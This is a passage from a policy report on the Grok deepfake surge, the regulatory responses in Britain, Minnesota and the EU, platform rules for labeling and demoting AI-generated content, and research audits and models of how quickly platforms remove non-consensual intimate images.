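The law also treats hosts and tool makers differently. Ofcom contacted X eight days after onset and opened its investigation a week later, but its powers covered only part of the abuse. Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on February 3, that the Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, search services and publishers of pornography. A chatbot that draws a picture for one person without searching the web is generally outside the Act. The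 Act does apply if users can share the picture with others on the service. It also applies if the picture is pornographic, and the provider must then check users' ages.

Ofcom could therefore investigate what the Grok account posted on X, but not how the standalone Grok made illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. On the same day, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a case against X and xAI over their use of personal data.

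Ofcom has moved slowly since then. It sent X legally binding requests for information in January. It also planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed the case on October 14. Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom then stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content but continued investigating its duties on illegal content, including intimate images.

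Ofcom's case was still open in early December, almost 11 months after it began. Ofcom has promised an update before the end of the year. If it finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company reply before making a final decision.

The European Commission opened its case on January 26. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the site, and whether X submitted a special risk report before launch, which the Digital Services Act requires for a feature that critically changes a large platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, though AI Forensics observed that X had named generative AI in general as a significant source of risk.

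X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle, who studied the corporate and technical links between the two, concluded that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have covered it. But AI Forensics considers Grok's own website and app to be currently outside the Digital Services Act, so a ruling against X might not affect them. AI Forensics suggests that the EU's AI Office investigate xAI instead, because the company signed a voluntary code that commits it to identifying risks such as non-consensual intimate images.

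The European Commission had announced no decision on Grok by December 3, 2026, and its order to preserve documents runs only to the end of the year. In a comparable case, the Commission began proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced its first findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later, on December 3, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028, and a fine could come only after that.

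### Bans on the tools

Lawmakers have banned nudification tools directly, which avoids the question of whether Grok belongs to X. Minnesota was the first state to do so. A House committee heard its bill on February 19, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 7. Three women told the committee about a man they had trusted, who had used photographs of them and dozens of others to make fake pornography. Their case predated the Grok surge and did not involve X. Grok first came up in March, when the anti-violence organization RAINN gave legislators the estimate of 3 million images without naming X.

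*Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarizes the law, which bars websites, apps and other services from letting users generate images of a real person's intimate parts. It penalizes the provider rather than the user, and covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Intimate parts include the inner thigh and buttocks, so the ban apparently covers many bikini edits as well as nudes.

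xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law restricts protected expression, can reach consensual images, and makes a company liable for what users create even if the company has safeguards. It would prefer the definitions in the Take It Down Act and an exception for parody. Molly Kelley, one of the women who testified, objects that existing laws punish sharing an image, while the harm starts when somebody makes it. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office added that any free-speech interest belongs to xAI's users and that the company can simply adjust its tool. The state also pointed out that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation, including lawsuits over Grok's images.

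The courts have not yet decided whether the Minnesota law is constitutional. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, after the law had been in force for two months, a federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

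The European Union's ban, an addition to its AI Act, took effect on December 2, 2026. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The ban applies to general image generators as well as dedicated nudification apps, so it covers Grok's app and website, which may fall outside the Digital Services Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

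Minnesota's law took effect 31 weeks after the surge on X, and the EU's ban took effect 48 weeks after it. Motherboard reported on DeepNude in June 2019, seven years and one month before Minnesota's law took effect and seven years and five months before the EU's ban did.

The EU ban had little visible effect on its first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online that afternoon. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million from the EU. The one site that had apparently gone offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. Its guidelines on what the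 ban covers are still a draft, and comments are due by January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

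## Surveys of platform rules on AI-generated content

The cases so far are documented because something went wrong publicly. Many platforms wrote rules on AI-generated content without a scandal, and others still have no such rules.

### Forty platforms in spring 2025

*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, by Lan Gao and colleagues, studies 40 popular social platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Yelp, Pixiv and Pornhub. Between April and June 2025, the researchers used a program to collect 2,518 pages that mentioned AI, such as terms of service, help pages and company blogs, and then checked them by hand. They found explicit rules for AI-generated content at 27 of the platforms, most of which combined several approaches. At the other 13, only the general rules applied.

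| Approach | Platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying existing rules to AI content | 25 | Pornhub's ban on nonconsensual content names deepfakes |
| Disclosure or labels | 18 | YouTube creators must disclose realistic synthetic scenes |
| Tools or guidance for users | 17 | Pixiv lets users hide AI-generated works |
| Controls on the platform's own AI tools | 14 | TikTok labels what its own generator makes |
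| Limits on earning money | 6 | Medium does not let writers put AI-generated articles behind its paywall |
| Limits on posting AI content as such | 5 | Stack Overflow and Yelp ban it |

Extending an existing rule takes little work. SoundCloud, for instance, added a mention of artificial intelligence to its ban on impersonation. Only five of the 25 platforms explained how they detect AI content that breaks such rules, so many may have changed little in practice.

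Of the 18 platforms with a policy on labels, 14 asked some or all users to disclose AI content. The other four, including LinkedIn and X, labeled only what their own systems detected. Thirteen platforms added labels automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let users appeal wrong labels. Five threatened to penalize users who repeatedly failed to disclose AI content.

Only nine of the platforms define AI-generated content, and their definitions also differ. TikTok includes anything that machine learning has modified, while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, includes a work only if AI did all or most of the production. An illustrator who uses AI to fill in a background has therefore made AI-generated content by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's.

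### Why one snapshot cannot date a rule

A survey like this does not show when a rule was adopted, so Stack Overflow's December 2022 ban counts the same as a labeling rule published in May 2025. Of the 40 platforms, 27 had an explicit rule by 31 months after ChatGPT's release, and the other 13 still had none after at least 28 months. The median lag is therefore at most 31 months, but it could be far shorter. Some rules, such as X's ban on sexual deepfakes, are older than ChatGPT.

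A single survey also misses rules that a company has withdrawn. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, caught one such case. According to Duong (2026), in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*, the company revised its conditions for earning money from videos in April 2026, deleting a ban on formulaic, template-based content and with it the only mention of AI tools. In July, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos. A survey of its payment rules in June would have found no limit on AI content and missed both the older rule and the newer one.

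### Reddit's communities, counted twice

Surveying the same communities twice can at least show that a rule appeared between two dates. Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) copied these rules in July 2023 and November 2024, and compared the 227,737 English-language subreddits that were listed both times. They used a language model to classify whether each set of rules covered AI, after refining its instructions until its answers closely matched their own.

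| Subreddits with AI rules | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The overall share of subreddits with an AI rule is low partly because most subreddits publish no rules at all. Among those that do, the share with an AI rule rose from 2.0% to 3.9%. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, the biggest 1% of subreddits were already 14 times as likely as the average subreddit to have an AI rule, but five in six of these large subreddits still had none in November 2024.

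Communities devoted to art or celebrities made up almost a third of the subreddits with AI rules, but only 6% of those that had rules but none on AI. Social support groups were less likely than others to have AI rules. The researchers sorted communities by topic only for the second survey, so these figures show which communities had AI rules by late 2024, not which adopted them first. Art communities were plausibly early, because image generators spread before ChatGPT did, and 57% of the AI rules concerned images or art, while only 7% mentioned text. In celebrity communities, most AI rules also banned "fakes," usually meaning heavily edited photographs, so some are probably old rules against Photoshop that were extended to cover AI.

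More than half of the AI rules on Reddit were outright bans, and 18% required disclosure. But of 40 big platforms, 18 use labels and two ban AI content. Like Clarkesworld's editor, Reddit's moderators lose no revenue by rejecting posts, and they have no AI tools to sell.

A count of rules is a poor measure of what communities think about AI. In earlier interviews by Lloyd and colleagues, many Reddit moderators said they wrote their rules after a problem with AI posts. A group whose members all dislike AI may never need to write that down. Rules therefore show where a dispute has already happened, and a rule written two years after ChatGPT's release could still have come soon after the community's first dispute.

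### From removal to labels

Meta announced one of the first platform-wide rules on AI-generated content on January 6, 2020. It said it would remove videos that AI had altered to make a person appear to say words they never said, if the average viewer was unlikely to notice. Satire was exempt. The rule proved too narrow in 2023, when a Facebook user posted a real clip of President Biden, edited so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The video did not break the rule because it was edited without AI and did not make him appear to say anything he hadn't said.

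Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions independently, ruled on the clip in February 2024. It agreed that the video could stay up but called the policy incoherent. The Board wanted Meta to cover audio and faked actions as well as faked speech, and to label most altered material instead of deleting it. In April 2024, Meta announced labels for a much wider range of material than the old policy covered, and it began applying them in May. In July it stopped removing videos solely for breaking the 2020 rule.

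TikTok began requiring labels on realistic synthetic scenes in April 2023, and YouTube gave creators a disclosure tool in March 2024. Counting from the August 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, labels took about 8 months to arrive at TikTok, 19 at YouTube and 21 at Meta.

Labels depend on creators disclosing their use of AI or on hidden markers that AI tools attach to their files. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), develops the main standard for these markers. Many open-weight models attach no marker, and a determined user can remove one. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many labeled posts users saw, but that number doesn't show how much AI content went unlabeled.

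Meta's disclosure requirement also had a large gap. In April 2026, a Meta help page still required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images, and gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. The month before, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta "must do more to address the proliferation of deceptive AI-generated content," as quoted in eMarketer's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

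### Music streaming

Music services limited the reach of AI content earlier than most social platforms. Udio, which generates complete songs from text prompts, opened to the public in April 2024. In January 2025 the French streaming service Deezer introduced a detector and reported that it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks each day, 10% of all uploads. The daily number reached 20,000 (18%) by April and 50,000 (34%) by November. In June 2025, 14 months after Udio's release, Deezer began labeling these tracks and, at the same time, excluding them from its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists.

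Deezer said in June 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks accounted for about 0.5% of its streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that bots had played the songs to collect royalties. Streaming services generally pay artists from a shared pool according to their number of streams, so each fake stream takes money from real musicians. Social platforms, by contrast, earn advertising money from AI-generated videos that hold people's attention, so they have less reason to act.

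Spotify announced its rules on September 25, 2025, 17 months after Udio's release, and Indicator covered them the next day. Spotify banned unauthorized voice clones and promised a filter that would stop recommending spam uploads. The filter targets mass uploads and duplicates, much as Google's rule on scaled content does for web pages. Spotify also adopted credits that can show separately whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. Unlike Deezer, it did not restrict AI music as such.

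Spotify said in July 2026 that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in the previous 12 months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). It had given the same number in September 2025 for the year before that, so the later figure may be a repetition. The figure covers spam of every kind, and the share that AI produced is unknown.

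### From labels to reduced reach

A feed shows users posts from accounts they follow and posts the platform recommends. A post that is ineligible for recommendation stays online but mostly reaches existing followers. Medium was already withholding promotion from fully AI-generated articles when Gao and colleagues did their survey. The larger social platforms followed in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Platform | Measure |
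|---|---|---|
| May | LinkedIn | Begins suppressing generic AI-generated posts |
| July 14 | TikTok | Plan to test detection of AI spam accounts on politics, finance and medicine |
| July 30 | LinkedIn | Button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop" |
| July 31 | Snapchat | Wholly AI-generated videos no longer recommended in its Spotlight feed |
| August 31 | Instagram | Limits on AI personas without a profile label |
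| December 2 | Instagram, Facebook | Limits on unlabeled realistic images, video and audio |

"Slop" is the common term for low-quality content mass-produced with AI. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, estimates that up to 41% of the long posts people saw on LinkedIn were probably fully AI-generated, along with about a third on X and a tenth on Reddit and Substack (404 Media, *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). Pangram collected the data through a browser extension, so the figures describe what the extension's users saw. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn disputed such estimates.

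LinkedIn said that more than a million people used its button in the first two weeks, and that members saw 40% less slop than a few weeks earlier. A million is under 0.1% of its registered users, but far more people than most companies hear from about a single problem. The 40% is harder to interpret because LinkedIn counted only what its own system classified as slop, so the measured amount would also fall if authors learned to write posts that the system missed.

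YouTube responded by restricting payments. In July 2025 it renamed its rule against repetitious videos, which now covers "inauthentic content" that creators mass-produce from templates. Gupta (2026) reports in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under the policy in 2026. In July it clarified which AI-assisted videos can still earn money.

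When Instagram launched a voluntary "AI creator" label in May 2026, it promised that the label would not affect recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On August 31, about 27 months after Meta began labeling AI content, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of accounts that feature an artificial person but lack the label. Bell (2026) pointed out in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the rule did not affect other kinds of slop.

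The December 2 rule applies to posts by any account. It extended the labeling requirement to photorealistic still images, which closed the gap in the earlier help page (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). If Meta detects an unlabeled post that needs a label, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post. The creator can add the label or ask for a review. Repeat offenders face limits on their whole profile or page, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026).

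Instagram's labeling rule exempts cartoons, obviously stylized material and minor edits, and the company says that labeling a post does not reduce its reach (Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Meta therefore penalizes undisclosed AI use, whereas Snapchat does not recommend wholly AI-generated videos even when their makers disclose it. Instagram creators still have some reason not to disclose AI use, since viewers may skip labeled posts and the company admits that its systems do not catch everything. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because Futurism's reporters had repeatedly found Meta leaving up realistic AI videos of child abuse.

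### Imitation, pressure or better detection

Copying between platforms explains the label rules of 2023 and 2024 better than the measures of 2026. Six platforms in the 2025 survey required labels for content that looks real, though three of them belong to Meta. In summer 2026, LinkedIn and Snapchat announced different rules a day apart, too little time for either to have copied the other. Gupta states that the companies acted without coordinating, but the article gives no evidence for this. It relies on the head of Billo, which connects brands with video creators and so benefits if platforms penalize AI-made videos.

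Substack showed the clearest reaction to a competitor when it let readers scan posts with Pangram's detector in July. Its chief executive said the company did not want to become LinkedIn, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*.

Pressure from users is better documented. In July 2026 Instagram removed an option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) concluded from this and similar retreats that the platforms had overestimated their users' enthusiasm for AI. Search Engine Journal linked Snapchat's decision to a Gallup poll in which 42% of Generation Z, Snapchat's main audience, felt anxious about AI.

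There is much less evidence of pressure from advertisers. Meta began labeling AI-made ads automatically on June 1, and Google added a panel on July 9 that explains how an ad was made. Both measures burden advertisers, and neither was a response to their complaints.

Regulators also often influence platform rules. The transparency rules of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, two days after Snapchat's announcement. They require AI companies to mark their output and publishers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law may well have sped up labeling, but it does not require platforms to stop recommending labeled content, so it cannot fully explain Snapchat's rule.

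Better detection would explain why platforms introduced labels before they reduced the reach of AI content, since they can ask users to disclose AI content without a detector but need one to demote content that users hide. Deezer fits this pattern because it built its detector first. LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests, although The Next Web noted that the company gave no data on false positives.

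The missing false-positive rate affects what share of flagged posts are human-written. If 41% of long posts on LinkedIn are AI-written, and the system targets all AI posts, not only generic ones, and catches 94% of them, it would flag 385 AI-written posts out of every 1,000 long posts. Wrongly flagging 10% of the human-written posts would add 59, or 13% of all flagged posts. At the 32% error rate that Stack Exchange measured for commercial detectors in 2023, about a third of the flagged posts would be human-written.

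Unreliable detection can also lead platforms to reduce the reach of AI content. Gao and colleagues interpret its demotion at Medium and Yelp as a practical response to detectors that are not accurate enough to justify removing posts. A wrongly flagged writer loses some readers but keeps the post and the account. Meta's record is also evidence against detection as the main cause of its limits on reach. By spring 2025 its platforms already had classifiers for AI content and penalties for repeated failure to disclose, but the limits came more than a year later.

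The quality of detection helps explain why companies chose demotion over removal. So many measures arrived in one summer probably mainly because the platforms faced the same angry users and the same European deadline. If so, the six companies are not independent cases, and they provide far less evidence about typical lags than six companies responding to separate events would.

### The platforms' own AI tools

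Some of the same companies also encourage people to make AI content. In spring 2025, 17 of the 40 platforms in the survey offered their own AI tools, and 14 of those had tools for creative work. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote* observed that LinkedIn still had a prominent "rewrite with AI" button when the company criticized automated posts in May 2026. In July, LinkedIn announced that it was replacing a similar tool, "enhance your post," with one that only proofreads. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, continues to promote AI across its products.

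Other companies wrote their rules to keep their own tools useful. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* promises that videos edited with Snapchat's AI tools remain eligible for recommendation, but does not mention edits made with other companies' tools. Meta's labels do not reduce a post's reach, so people can use its generators freely as long as they disclose that they did.

In October 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told an artist who had complained about AI copies of his work that a ban on AI content would be impractical. He added that Instagram does not reduce a post's reach merely because AI made it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*). Two months earlier, Hutchinson had predicted that some social platform would soon ban AI content entirely. No large platform with its own AI tools has done so.

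## Takedown audits and models of delay

Platforms rarely publish figures that show whether their rules on AI content work, so outsiders have to test them, as they did on X in 2024.

### Fifty images on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used an image generator to make nude images of five women who do not exist. They opened ten X accounts, and each posted all five images over two days with the same pornographic hashtags. They waited at least ten days to see whether X would find the images itself, then reported all 50.

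The researchers posed as the women in the pictures and reported the posts of five accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. About a week later, they reported the other five accounts' posts as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly on request.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
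|---|---|---|
| Images | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 25 hours | 25 | 0 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fastest removal took about 13 hours. X never responded to the nudity reports.

The same five pictures were reported through both forms, so neither the images nor the site can explain the difference. The main difference was the legal force behind the report. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability for the infringement, while X was not legally accountable at the time for ignoring its own nudity policy. Li said, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

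The copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. A short copyright message had failed in a trial run, so the final one was longer. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot have. X may have set the nudity reports aside for that reason, though it never told the reporters so. X also allows consensual pornography, and reviewers cannot tell from a picture whether the woman agreed to its publication. They cannot tell who owns the copyright either, yet X removed the pictures reported for copyright within a day.

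X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not separate decisions. Counting each batch as one decision leaves five for each reporting route. If the route made no difference and X had granted five of the ten requests, all five would be copyright requests by chance only once in 252 times, so the gap between the two routes is very unlikely to be luck. The 20-hour average is a less reliable guide to X's usual speed, since it comes from a single round of reports about new accounts with few followers. All five invented women were white and young, and the posts averaged eight views in three weeks. X might respond differently to a picture that is spreading quickly.

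Using real victims' pictures would have repeated the abuse, so the team used generated faces and checked each one with facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure it resembled no real person. They did not promote the posts, and chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators who would have to look at them. Their university's ethics board classed the project as outside its rules because it had no human subjects, which the researchers took as a sign of such boards' limits. The audit still put 50 more pornographic deepfakes online, where strangers could see them.

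The copyright claims were also false, made in the names of invented people with randomly generated addresses, but X deleted 25 pictures and suspended five accounts in response. Critics of the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty expect it to cause this kind of unchecked deletion. The audit supports both sides of that dispute, since a legal duty led to fast removal with apparently very little checking.

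Few victims of deepfakes can use the copyright route. The copyright usually belongs to whoever took the picture, and X passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image. Copyright law does not produce fast removal everywhere, either. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging app Telegram, looked at copyright notices about channels where Telegram had not confirmed any takedown. A median of 31.4% of the reported posts came down for publishers that valued receiving detailed reports of piracy, compared with 12.7% for those that had asked for only links.

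Nobody appears to have repeated the X audit and published the results since the 48-hour duty began. The closest is Indicator's check of reporting forms the week the duty began, which found that X had added an option named after the Act. Meta told the reporters that it had already been complying for several months. A repeat audit could submit the same kind of image through X's new option, although the testers would again have to sign a statement for an invented person. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to publish their own results under the Act.

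### Before and after the report

Takedown time is measured from when somebody reports an item, so it leaves out the time spent finding the picture and the right form. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026 and recorded every screen and question. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab published their study, *Mapping the Burden*, in June.

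Most of the seven platforms keep a reported image visible while they review it, and some responses hide it only from the person who reported it. None of the platforms defines consent. X's policy still covers pictures "taken or appear to be taken" without consent, wording that fits photographs better than AI-generated images. Victims have to repeat the process on every site where the picture appears, and searching for it can push it higher in search results and recommendations.

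Harlan and colleagues want platforms to remove a picture as soon as somebody attests that it shows her without her consent, then check the claim and restore the picture if the claim was false. This would spare victims the wait of up to two days that American law allows, but malicious reports would also get pictures removed immediately, so the proposal depends on an appeals process that the Take It Down Act does not require. Because they studied the forms, they could not measure how often or how quickly platforms remove anything. Some companies may also have changed their forms when the legal duty to remove pictures began.

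Li's later interviews with 13 victims, in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), are consistent with the X audit. The victims described reporting as hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common that experience is, but they can explain why many victims give up before any response time can be measured.

Search results can also outlast the pictures they link to. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites that host deepfake pornography or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament in late September 2026. For ten members, Google still returned results from CFAKE, which the US government had seized in June. These dead links keep the politicians' names attached to a pornographic site. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines drop every result from a domain once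 authorities seize it.

### Test posts and AI labels

Labeling rules are easier to audit because auditors can test them with harmless AI images. In October 2025 Indicator reported posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest labeling rate, at 55%, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

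*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes how the publication repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the remaining gap comes from the markers that generators attach to their files. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the press industry's standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognized some of Meta's own images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta marks its files with a different standard. This difference does not explain why Instagram did worst overall.

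These audits tested an easy case, since the large companies behind the generators had promised to mark their output, but the test posts left out the labels that honest creators add themselves. AI Forensics counted real posts in search results and found labels on about half of the AI imagery on TikTok. On Instagram, 3 of 13 posts (23%) had labels, but with so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

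Instagram was still failing to label six out of seven test images 22 months after Meta began labeling AI content in May 2024. Both Indicator audits came before Meta's December limits on unlabeled realistic content. Unless Meta's detection has improved greatly since March, most people who ignore the new rule will face no penalty.

### How delay changes exposure

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, estimated how long illegal posts stay online and how much harm their removal still prevents. They used a public database of moderation decisions that platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act. They measured the time from posting to decision for about 512,000 decisions from 2024 in which five platforms had classified the content as illegal. They excluded X because its entries looked suspicious. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency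 Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that X reported only 0.22 million decisions for about 65 million monthly users, while Facebook reported 184 million for 262 million.

Truong and colleagues fitted a curve to each platform's delays. The share of illegal posts still online after t days is

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the average time a post stays up. The last column of the table applies this formula to the first 48 hours.

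| Platform | Average delay τ | Still online 48 hours after posting |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | 72% |
| Facebook | 31 days | 94% |
| Instagram | 87 days | 98% |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 99% |
| YouTube | 286 days | 99% |

More than nine in ten of the YouTube cases were about copyright, and none of these figures is specific to AI. TikTok's 12,271 cases of non-consensual intimate images also had an average delay of six days. The curve fits short delays fairly well but underestimates how many posts stay up for a very long time, so the researchers call their averages optimistic.

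These delays are measured from when a post goes up, but the 48-hour duty starts when the post is reported. Most platforms say their median time to handle a report is under 24 hours. If that is accurate, most of the delay in the table came before anyone had reported or detected the post, and a deadline for answering reports would not shorten that part.

Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts, based on real follower links from Twitter, to estimate how takedown delay affects exposure. At each step an account can post something new, reshare a message from its feed or do nothing, favoring messages that are appealing, recent and popular when it reshares. A small share of messages are illegal, and the program deletes each of these with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ) at every step. An illegal message therefore survives t steps with probability e^(−t/τ), which matches the fitted curve.

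The simulation measures the result in three ways. Prevalence is the average share of illegal messages in users' feeds:

I = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Here f₁ is the illegal share of the first user's feed, and N is the number of users. Reach is the number of people who see at least one illegal message. Impressions are the total views of illegal messages, so one person can add several. The effect of removal is the percentage by which each measure falls compared with a simulation without removal. If illegal messages made up 1% of feeds without removal and 0.4% with it, the reduction in prevalence would be 60%.

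When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut prevalence, reach and impressions by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. The effect on prevalence shrank steadily with longer delays and became negligible at about 46 days. By this estimate, removal on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to reduce the amount of illegal material in circulation, though it still mattered to anyone who might have found a particular post later.

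The general pattern in this result is more reliable than the nine-hour threshold. In the simulation, people see only what the accounts they follow have shared, whereas platforms such as TikTok also recommend posts from strangers. The simulation also assumes that illegal messages are as appealing as any others, and that deleting a message removes it from every feed, with no saved copies. The researchers expect that if illegal content is more engaging in reality, their model understates the harm from delay. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti et al., 2026) describes checking such simulations against real data as a recognized difficulty, and outsiders have no view counts for illegal posts to check this one against.

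Germany and Austria used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down, partly because platforms would have had to judge legality without time to wait for a court. Truong and colleagues suggest immediate removal for obvious cases and reduced visibility for doubtful ones during review, rather than simply shorter legal deadlines. Platforms already use feed ranking against AI spam, and it would limit the spread of a reported picture before anyone decided whether it was illegal.

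### One post and three removal times

The value of a deadline depends on how fast people lose interest in a post. Suppose a post's views decay with a half-life of 12 hours, so it gets half of all the views it will ever get in the first 12 hours, a quarter in the next 12, and so on. Removing it after t hours prevents the views still to come:

share prevented = 2^(−t/12)

Removal after one hour prevents 94% of the views, removal after 24 hours prevents 25%, and removal after 48 hours prevents 6%. The table repeats the calculation for a post whose views decline faster and for one whose views decline more slowly.

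| Half-life of views | Removed after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 89% prevented | 6% | 0.4% |
| 12 hours | 94% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 days | 99% | 79% | 63% |

Li and colleagues cite research that popular hashtags lose attention after about 17 hours, so a half-life of 12 hours is plausible for a post in a feed. With that half-life, cutting the deadline from 48 to 24 hours would prevent another 19% of the post's total views, and a 12-hour deadline would prevent half of them. A picture that people find by searching for a name may have a much longer half-life, in which case a 48-hour deadline would prevent a far larger share of its views.

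These figures assume that somebody reports the post at once. If the victim finds and reports it after three days, immediate removal would prevent only 1.6% of its views, and removal 48 hours later would prevent 0.1%. The audited copyright images had been up for 17 to 19 days before the researchers reported them, so if the images had spread in the usual way, X's 20-hour response would have prevented almost no views.

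An average delay has a different effect from a deadline of the same length. If removal times follow the curve P(t), some posts disappear early, and the share of views prevented is

1 / (1 + 0.69 τ/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 12 hours, an average delay of one day prevents 42% of the views, compared with 25% if every post comes down at exactly 24 hours. TikTok's average of six days would prevent 11%.

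The example leaves out resharing, which makes early removal more valuable because removing a post early also stops followers from passing on copies. It also counts every view as equally harmful, but the last 6% of views may harm a woman more than the first 94% if they include her classmates or employer.

### What a rule's date establishes

The publication date of a rule shows when a company accepted responsibility for a problem, but it is weak evidence of when users gained protection. X has banned sexual deepfakes since February 2018, yet in 2024 none of the 25 reports under its nudity policy led to a removal. The lag between X's written rule and working enforcement is therefore at least six years, and it had not ended by 2024.

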